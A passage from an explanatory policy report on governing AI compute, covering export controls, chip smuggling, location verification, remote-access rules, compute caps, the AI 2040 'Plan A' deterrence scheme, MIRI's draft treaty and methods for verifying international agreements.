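| Public compute | Small research programme | Shared supercomputers, larger sites planned | State-backed computing hubs |

### Export licences and smuggling

Export licensing lets a government decide who gets a chip before the seller ships it. The United States can apply its rules to chips from Taiwanese factories because the factories depend on American technology to make them. It has required licences for the most advanced AI chips sold to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later.

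The US has since both tightened and loosened its export policy. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that officials had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by the end of May 2026. If all of these had been H200s and had arrived, they would have increased China's stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents by more than 40%.

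Few of the chips approved for sale to China seem to have arrived. The records list them as approved but not shipped. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and has now stopped shipping them. At an assumed $30,000 each, those sales would amount to 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

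Congress may soon take part of the decision away from the president. On December 3 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding several chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Scott's was the last approval the chip bills needed to be added (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bills have a good chance of becoming law.

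Smuggling is the main weakness of export licences. A buyer in a third country orders the chips legally, then sends them to China or sells them to someone who does. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of this and pointed out that one of its systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts that with his Senate testimony on December 3, 2026: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

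Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 is about 3% of all the AI computing power sold by then, but about a third of what China has. Export controls therefore work well for keeping China far behind the United States, but badly for stopping a Chinese company from having any particular capability, because even 1% of the smuggled chips could run several thousand agents.

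Export controls also have drawbacks. They concentrate power in the countries that already have the compute, and they give China more reason to build its own chip industry, though Sastry and colleagues note that some people think it would have done so anyway.

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, another of the bills, would require sellers to be able to tell whether an exported chip has been moved somewhere it isn't allowed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods: inspections, statements by the company holding the chips, and signals from the chips themselves.

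The third method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Each 1,000 kilometres of fibre adds 10 milliseconds to a round trip, so a reply within 3 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. A chip that is supposed to be in Singapore therefore can't pass the test from Shanghai, unless someone has copied its secret key.

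The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Foster's account is easy to believe because the physics is simple, but a working system also has to keep the keys safe on millions of chips.

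In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, identifies gaps in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of signals, and owners could move smuggled chips back before an inspector came. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice. The department would also have up to a year to introduce the first requirements.

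Location checks also can't identify who is using a chip, however well the rules are drafted, because they only show where it is. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would pass every check.

### Checking who rents them

A cloud company knows who pays for its chips, how many they use and for how long, and it can cut a customer off in minutes. It is therefore well placed to enforce rules on how people use compute.

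Until November 2026, American rules mostly did not cover rented computing. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing to Chinese technology companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a rule intended to stop this.

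Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule on remote access to GPUs. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

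"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 H100s. A chip that can use numbers of several lengths counts at its highest score. A GB300's highest score is about 60,000, on 4-bit numbers, so the limit equals only about 200 GB300s, enough for roughly 500 frontier agents or 11,500 efficient ones.

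This very low limit makes the rule unusually relevant to AI workforces. The rule applies to access to compute, whether the customer trains models or runs agents, and it adds up the compute at sites that share work over a network. A Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s at each of many unconnected data centres, but it would need more than 1,300 of them to reach the 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were expected to rent in 2026.

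The easier way around the rule is to hide the customer. A start-up in Singapore with a Chinese owner behind two holding companies may look like any other client, and the seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the real user. The rule could also change, since it is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, and the government is divided over it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department normally writes such rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department had resisted it "to the bitter end".

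The rule doesn't apply to ordinary American customers. An American company can rent a million chips for its agents without telling the government what the agents do. In the EU, the AI Act puts its duties mainly on companies that develop, sell or use AI, rather than on those that rent out the chips.

### Reports and licences for large users

A government can't regulate an AI workforce well without knowing its size. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and total power of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A company could therefore have run tens of thousands of agents at a smaller site without reporting it. President Trump revoked the order in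 January 2025.

California now requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use. None of these rules requires a company to say how many agents it runs. Epoch AI had to work out the figures in the first table from financial accounts, power disclosures and its own study of data centres.

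Some companies publish more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute and how much of their AI research is done by AI. This would be useful because the same million chips can serve customers or speed up the development of the next model. But a company that reports voluntarily can stop, or choose definitions that make it look good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would put independent evaluators inside the companies. He also proposes speed limits to prevent AI from taking over AI research completely.

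Licensing goes further than reporting, because the company needs permission first. A government could require a licence for any site above a certain size, or for any company whose total compute exceeds a limit. Neither the United States nor the EU has such a system for AI. Data centres there do need permits, but for things like noise, water and emissions.

A company could easily avoid a limit on the size of a site by spreading its agents over many small sites. A limit on each company's total compute, including what it rents, would work better, but the regulator would need records from every cloud provider. Sastry and colleagues also report objections that licences of any kind may keep new companies out, centralise power, or let the largest companies influence the regulator. These objections are serious because fear of concentrated power is one of the main reasons to regulate compute.

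### Taxes and public compute

A tax on compute could pay for retraining or income support if agents replaced many workers, and it might slow the replacement a little. The chips made from 2025 through 2027 should cost their owners $520 billion to $890 billion a year, so a 10% tax on that cost would raise $52 billion to $89 billion a year.

A 10% tax on compute would not discourage much use, because a frontier agent's hardware costs about a dollar an hour and the tax would add ten cents. A tax high enough to protect jobs would have to be many times the cost of the hardware, and most office work could then move to agents in another country. The tax paid would also fall as models became more efficient, even if they were replacing more people.

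The US government takes 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales to China, which is the nearest thing the country has to a compute tax. If that share applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's third-quarter sales, it came to $600 million. Most domestic policy instead lowers taxes on compute, with states such as Texas giving data centres large exemptions.

Publicly owned compute can spread control without restricting anyone. The United States, Britain and the EU all have programmes that give researchers access to AI chips, but these programmes are small. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, about 1.4% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The €20 billion the EU has planned for its still unbuilt AI gigafactories would pay for about half a gigawatt, at $44 billion per gigawatt.

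That is enough for universities to test large models and check companies' claims, but not to compete with the companies' own workforces. A government could get more compute sooner by buying time on existing clouds, but this would strengthen the companies that already own the chips.

### Why training thresholds miss the agents

Training thresholds became popular because they are simple. A developer can estimate in advance how many operations a training run will take, and for years the models trained with the most operations were also the most capable. A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore cover only the few most powerful models.

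The link between training compute and capability has weakened. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set new records. In a forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that because Kaplan said "most", the largest models, such as Fable, could have used more. Even so, a law that applied only above 10^26 operations would miss models that were among the best in the world when they came out.

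Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, draws the same conclusion. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, the level the EU uses. McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also wants rules to depend partly on what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

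Lowering the training compute threshold helps only for a while. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, or adapt an existing model for less than 1% of the compute used to train it. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can perform like a frontier model if it makes many attempts at a problem or reasons for longer. That moves the compute from training to inference, where the threshold doesn't apply.

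OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that this measure does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, later training in which a model learns by practising tasks. Three Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

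A more basic problem for an AI workforce is that the size of a training run doesn't show how many copies of the model will work afterwards. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and runs it on 4,000 GB300s, which gives it about 10,000 frontier agents. Another company downloads a free model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and uses an entire one-gigawatt campus to run it. If that model is as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the second company has 23 million agents. Only the first company's model exceeds the thresholds in California and the EU.

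Total inference compute also far exceeds any threshold. In 2025, OpenAI's chips performed about 10^25 operations a day to run its models, so they reached 10^26 in ten days.

### What happens under a fixed cap

A government could limit an AI workforce directly by setting a compute cap, a limit on how much compute capacity each company may own or use. A cap of 1 million H100-equivalents, or about one gigawatt of GB300s, would let each company run roughly 1 million frontier agents.

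The cap stays the same, but the compute that each task needs keeps falling. Developers find smaller models that do the same work, and agents that need fewer tokens to do it. The 13-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI found in the price of a fixed level of performance gives a rough idea of the speed. Some of that comes from better chips, which give about 30% more computing for the same money each year. Dividing 13 by 1.3 leaves a tenfold fall in compute per task, assuming that profit margins haven't changed. (Barnett cites estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, but those are for the compute needed to train a model.)

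If g is the yearly gain in efficiency, the number of agents after t years is:

agents = 1 million × g^t

The table uses a tenfold gain. It also uses a more cautious threefold gain, because the price data come from short benchmark problems. All the agents in the table are as capable as today's frontier agents.

| Years after the cap | Agents, threefold gain | Agents, tenfold gain | Cap that would keep agents at 1 million, tenfold gain |
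|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 1,000,000 H100-equivalents |
| 1 | 3 million | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 2 | 9 million | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 3 | 27 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |

The tenfold column probably goes up too fast, because each agent also needs memory for its KV cache, and that memory may shrink more slowly than the number of operations. But large gains are clearly possible, since a chip can already run 23 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with a frontier model, though the agents are less capable.

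To keep the number of agents constant, the government would have to cut the cap by two thirds or more every year. In the tenfold case, 1,000 H100-equivalents could run a million agents after three years. They would fit in six racks, which would be too small to find by satellite and which many companies could afford. After a year or two at most, a fixed cap therefore can no longer hold down the amount of ordinary work that AI does.

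Defenders of caps reply that a cap still limits whoever is at the frontier. Efficiency gains help every company, so one with ten times as much compute can still run ten times as many copies of the same model, or a better model that its rivals don't have enough compute to run. If all companies had the same cap, none could get far ahead by buying more chips. A cap would also slow the efficiency gains themselves, because researchers find them through experiments that need a lot of compute. McCandlish, who thinks algorithms explain much of the recent progress, still calls compute an important basis for AI research.

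This reply is right about power and progress, but it doesn't help with jobs or misuse. A cap directly limits a company's compute relative to others', so it addresses the worry that one company will have a far larger or smarter workforce than everyone else. The absolute number of agents would keep growing under the cap, and that number is what matters if the worry is that agents at today's level could replace accountants or help criminals.

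A cap in one country also gives companies a reason to build elsewhere. The United States is in the best position to prevent this, because it hosts most of the world's AI compute and can refuse export licences for chips going to sites abroad. But it could not stop China from filling data centres with Chinese-made chips.

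## Could countries agree to limit compute and check compliance?

Rival countries could probably count most of each other's AI chips within a year or two of agreeing to do so, but nobody can yet reliably check what those chips are used for. No known talks between governments are about limiting compute. A worldwide limit would have to include at least the United States and China, which together have received about 82% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022.

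### Plan A: slower research, many more chips

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do, unlike its earlier *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) until 2040. They mainly want to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI and progress becomes too fast for people to check.

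Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained Plan A's terms in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Countries would ban rapid, automated AI research. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, while customers' use of AI would stay private. Because the research would be public, companies in other countries would catch up. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the other countries check compliance. The group estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%.

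Plan A limits research much more than it limits chips. Under the plan's compute supplement, which Tom Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world's stock of compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, faster than today. It would then grow 1.3-fold to twofold a year until 2040.

These rates imply an enormous AI workforce. Dean, another co-author of Plan A, had forecast 100 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2027. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year for two more years, it would reach about 680 million, and three years of fivefold annual growth would bring it to 85 billion at the start of 2033. An H100-equivalent of GB300 capacity runs about one frontier agent today, so that would be roughly ten agents for every person alive. Even if computing per watt kept improving by 40% a year, the chips would need about 9,000 GW, or 18 times the US power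 supply. The scenario reaches this scale by assuming that AI and robots transform the economy, which grows about 85% in a year by 2032–33. That assumption is the most doubtful part of the numbers, but even if construction were a hundred times slower, the plan would allow far more AI labour than exists now.

From the mid-2030s, the countries would keep AI at the level of top human experts. Only 8% of Americans would still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and everyone would receive a share of the proceeds. Governments would also use tradable compute permits to limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

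### How mutually assured compute destruction works

All these extra chips would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous, because both sides could restart the race with far more compute than before. Plan A's answer is to let each country destroy the other's new chips:

1. Each country keeps an amount of compute equal to what it had before the deal, out of the other's reach.
2. The United States builds its new data centres near China, for example in Mongolia. China builds its own near the United States, for example in Canada.
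3. The new chips stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code.
4. If one country starts an intelligence explosion and ignores all protests, the other withholds the codes. It can also seize or destroy the sites.
5. The first country presumably retaliates, and both return to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

Kokotajlo would use both the codes and the foreign sites, because governments might not trust the codes alone. The sites' location is meant to make war less likely. If China had to fire missiles at data centres outside Washington, the conflict could easily become a world war, but China could take over a site in Mongolia with much less bloodshed.

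This would reverse the present pattern, in which American companies build mostly at home. Because compute would grow more than a hundredfold in three years, about 99% of the chips in 2033 would be new and within a rival's reach. Distance would matter little for office work, but power would be a big problem. Mongolia's whole grid supplies only about 2 GW, so companies would have to build nearly all the power plants too. Kokotajlo isn't committed to these two countries, but expects some country would accept the sites in return for money, part-ownership or a say in how AI develops.

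Davidson quotes an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times as fast. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) gives its lead author's best guess as 6 times, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The table applies these figures to an explosion that would take a year with 2030 levels of compute.

| Speed-up per tenfold increase | If the deal fails in 2033, with 100 times the compute | If it fails in 2040, with 10,000 times the compute |
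|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The last column is hard to believe, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones however many chips there are. But even a month would leave very little time to notice a violation, agree on what it meant and act.

Davidson's more serious objection is that the comparison with nuclear weapons counts against the plan. Nuclear deterrence stops a first strike because the attacker expects retaliation. Here the first strike is the punishment for breaking the deal, so fear of retaliation would discourage countries from enforcing it. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American compute and lose its own, or keep its chips and join the race. Under the plan, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China 20%. Mutual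 destruction would return the American share to 80% and China's to 8%, which gives China another reason not to act. Davidson adds that both countries could soon rebuild unless their chip factories and robots were destroyed too, and by then those factories and robots would be most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo replies that the threatened damage is deliberately severe, so that nobody destroys compute over a tariff. Countries would settle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He accepts that a country might call the others' bluff, but thinks the world would still have gained several years to study the risks. This is a fair defence of the delay, but a weaker one of the threat, which works only while each government fears an intelligence explosion more than an economic collapse.

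Davidson would start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that went well, but would find it very hard to destroy chips the economy already depended on. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Larsen thinks limits on compute might be easier to enforce than limits on research, and wants someone to work out a plan for "GPU arms control", in which countries limit their stocks of chips much as they once limited missiles.

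### A much stricter treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to halt progress towards it until someone finds a safe way to continue. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's reporting threshold, and monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

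Sixteen chips is a very low limit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a price of $40,000 per H100, so sixteen would cost $640,000, which many small companies could afford. Sixteen chips could run about 16 frontier agents or 370 efficient ones. Kokotajlo, by contrast, sees no need to track down start-ups with a small server, because he thinks about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres.

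The two proposals differ because MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Better algorithms might make small clusters dangerous in that time, so MIRI's draft also restricts some research. Monitored data centres could still run existing models, so the AI workforce would remain but stop getting much more capable.

*Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It covers checks on how owners use their chips. It comes with a warning that remote monitoring is probably not secure enough yet. Until it is, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off. MIRI's researchers accept that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets and might expose sensitive information, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

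### The opposite strategy: build more and faster

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to form a "compute coalition" and build as much as they can, arguing that the countries that host data centres will influence who controls AI and what values it has. They also think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so a race led by such governments would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents.

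No democracy has everything it needs, but a coalition could combine one member's land and power with another's capital and a third's chip industry. Some allies are far behind. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic. In the paper's financial model, countries catch up by connecting sites sooner. Doing so a year sooner would move India from fifth place to second, above Finland, Canada and the United States, while a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth.

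The big practical advantage of this strategy is that it needs neither China's consent nor foreign inspectors. It also increases the benefits of AI labour instead of limiting them. However, it relies on the democracies' companies and governments to use the compute safely, and it does nothing to slow a race between them.

A coalition would still need rules about what its members may host. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats this as a question of which equipment and work can go to which country, and on what conditions. For example, a government might let an ally run customer-service agents but keep the training of its most capable models at home.

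### Counting chips is easier than checking what they do

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to monitor when checking compliance with an agreement, because leading AI requires it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides ten possible methods into those a country can use alone, those that need access to the other side's sites, and those that need special hardware. The table covers the main methods.

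| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Who bought each chip and where it should be | Where a resold or smuggled chip went | Yes, if chipmakers share their records |
| Satellite images | That a large site exists, and roughly how much power it can use | What is happening inside, or where small sites are | Yes |
| Power records | How much electricity a site uses, and when | Whether it runs AI | Yes, if utilities share them |
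| Inspections | How many chips a declared site has, and whether they stay there | Whether there are other sites | Yes, if the host allows them |
| Signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it | Partly |
| Checks on use | Whether a site is training a new model or running an old one | What happens at undeclared sites | Only in pilot systems |

A register of advanced chips would be fairly easy to start because so few companies make them. Governments would have to use the makers' customer records to trace chips that have already been sold. Inspectors could then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says countries could do this immediately.

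Public information alone would not be enough to check compliance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems, but these make up only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's newer dataset covers about 44%. Intelligence agencies presumably know more. Combining methods also helps. For example, if an operator declared only a few hundred chips at a site that uses 500 MW, it would have to explain why the site uses so much power.

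Checking how chips are used is harder because inspections could expose the owner's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) names this trade-off between transparency and security as one of the main difficulties. Another is that even if inspectors confirm that one site runs customer service, they can't easily confirm that no other site is training a forbidden model.

Researchers at a 2026 workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a first design, which Cankaya describes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. The operator declares what the chips are doing. Devices added to the data centre provide evidence, and a separate group of computers checks it. For example, if the operator says the chips are running a particular model, those computers can repeat a small sample of the work and compare the answers. They can send only a very small amount of data out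 of the building, which protects the operator's models and customers.

Some parts of this already exist. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that repeats calculations from a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes its results. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which describes a system for rival states, is still a working draft whose author asks experts to find mistakes.

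Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the verification technology would take one to two years to prepare. That seems possible for a first version, but two governments that expect each other to cheat would probably want to test it for longer. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, since the group behind Plan A expects the equipment to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre, or $44 million to $440 million per gigawatt.

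### How much undeclared compute would matter?

Plan A estimates that countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the remaining 1.5% is 600,000, enough to run about 600,000 frontier agents or 14 million efficient ones. If China failed to declare 1.5% of its own chips, it would have roughly 70,000 H100-equivalents outside the agreement.

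Suppose a secret project had 1.5% as much compute as the declared project it was trying to beat. If ten times less compute makes an intelligence explosion 6 times slower, the secret project would need about 26 years to do what the declared project could do in one. Larsen's interval gives a range of 10 to 44 years. This extrapolates a long way from a rough rule, but it fits the estimate in *Introducing Plan A* that a secret project would need more than a decade.

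Kokotajlo also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the exact figures. If 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence within two years, the companies' far larger declared sites could do it in months, so the world would already be in great danger without a deal. This is a good reply to people who think hidden chips make any agreement pointless, but it applies only to the race to superintelligence. A deal that prevented a rival from taking the lead would not prevent misuse, because even 70,000 frontier agents could do a lot of spying or hacking.

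The 98.5% figure may also be optimistic, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled chips in China alone is more than 1.5% of the world's AI compute. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary data centres that China could declare, but Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where they all are. If so, it could not prove its good faith even if it wanted a deal, so he would either enforce export controls properly or repeal them.

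### Would both sides sign?

Under a freeze, American companies would give up most of the growth in compute and the income from it, because they plan most of the world's new capacity. But a freeze would also preserve their lead in compute of about seven to one over China. China has plenty of electricity and might otherwise narrow the gap, so it would have reason to object. Plan A instead lets China catch up in both chips and algorithms, and Davidson fears that China could then win a race if the deal collapsed.

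Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. He thinks Chinese leaders don't currently take the loss of control over AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side, but may change their minds if they see that they can't catch up. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published online, questions this. It puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, power plants and industrial robots. China may therefore be too confident to see a need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

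Another objection in the critique is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's new method, Chinese regulators think it is safe, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. Kokotajlo replies that even this would be better than the present, when neither side can see what the other is doing. He may be right, but a government is unlikely to give a rival power over its economy before it knows how the two governments would settle disputes.

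Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One of his ideas is to require AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%, and would slow China too because Chinese companies copy many American ideas. OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference in 2025, so under such a rule the same chips could run about 1.8 times as many agents. The rule would therefore address worries about superintelligence much better than worries about jobs.

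### What would a limit cost, and how long could it last?

A limit on compute means giving up some of the work that AI could do. If countries froze the world's stock at 40 million H100-equivalents, those chips could still run about 40 million frontier agents, which would work as many hours as 170 million full-time employees. Without the freeze, the world would have nearly 18 times as much compute after three more years of growth at 2.6-fold a year. The lost work might include medical research as well as customer service and bookkeeping.

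Plan A avoids most of this loss by letting the number of chips grow, but that growth is also why its collapse would be so dangerous. MIRI accepts the loss. How much is worth giving up depends mostly on how likely superintelligence seems. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario implausible and sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who expect near-omnipotent AI and those who don't. For people who share Lee's view, even a limit that requires little sacrifice may not be worthwhile.

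Efficiency gains would weaken an international limit just as they weaken a national one. Astral Codex Ten adds that they would eventually make compliance impossible to verify, because once a university's computers could train a dangerous model, no country could be sure that another wasn't doing so. Plan A is therefore meant to achieve its aims within a decade or two. MIRI would slow the gains by restricting research, but those restrictions would be harder to check than the number of chips, because researchers can work on algorithms almost anywhere.

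Monitoring would also reduce privacy. According to the same online critique, under Plan A only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would come with a guarantee that no records are kept of customers' use. Another 100 million would have a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. If most work ran through AI, governments could inspect nearly all of it. Kokotajlo replies that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that governments could spy on people's use of AI even without a deal.

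### Could enforcement start a war?

Any serious agreement needs a response to cheating, but a response severe enough to work could lead to war. An intelligence explosion gives no signal as clear as a nuclear missile launch, which radar can detect and both sides understand. Experts might disagree for days about whether some research was dangerous, and a country that struck by mistake would destroy a large part of two economies.

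A government could also use its power to destroy compute for purposes other than enforcing the treaty. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips during a dispute over Taiwan. Kokotajlo replies that the danger exists even without a treaty, since a country that feared a rival's superintelligence might attack its data centres. Foreign sites and shut-off codes would give that country a less violent option, but this helps only if the codes work and the loser accepts the result.

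A milder agreement, in which countries exchanged registers and allowed inspections, would carry much less risk. Countries could respond to a violation with sanctions or by resuming their own construction. This would not stop a determined government from violating the agreement, but neither side would have to give the other control over its economy.

### Where diplomacy stands

At a summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI, but the United States and China are not discussing limits on compute. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that the presidents did not discuss export controls, partly because getting them lifted had become less urgent for China.

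In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

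MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend modest talks in which the two countries exchange technical advice on shared problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, and do not negotiate over export controls. Such talks are much easier to achieve than an arms-control treaty. They would not limit the size of either country's AI workforce, but regular contact between technical experts could make inspections easier to arrange later.

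Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for a "Manchester Compact". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

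None of the four aims limits compute or requires countries to declare their chips. The independent checks could become a first step towards that, since inspectors would need some access to the companies' systems. Krasodomski (2026) warns in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China to join. Without them, the compact would apply to countries that together have less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power.
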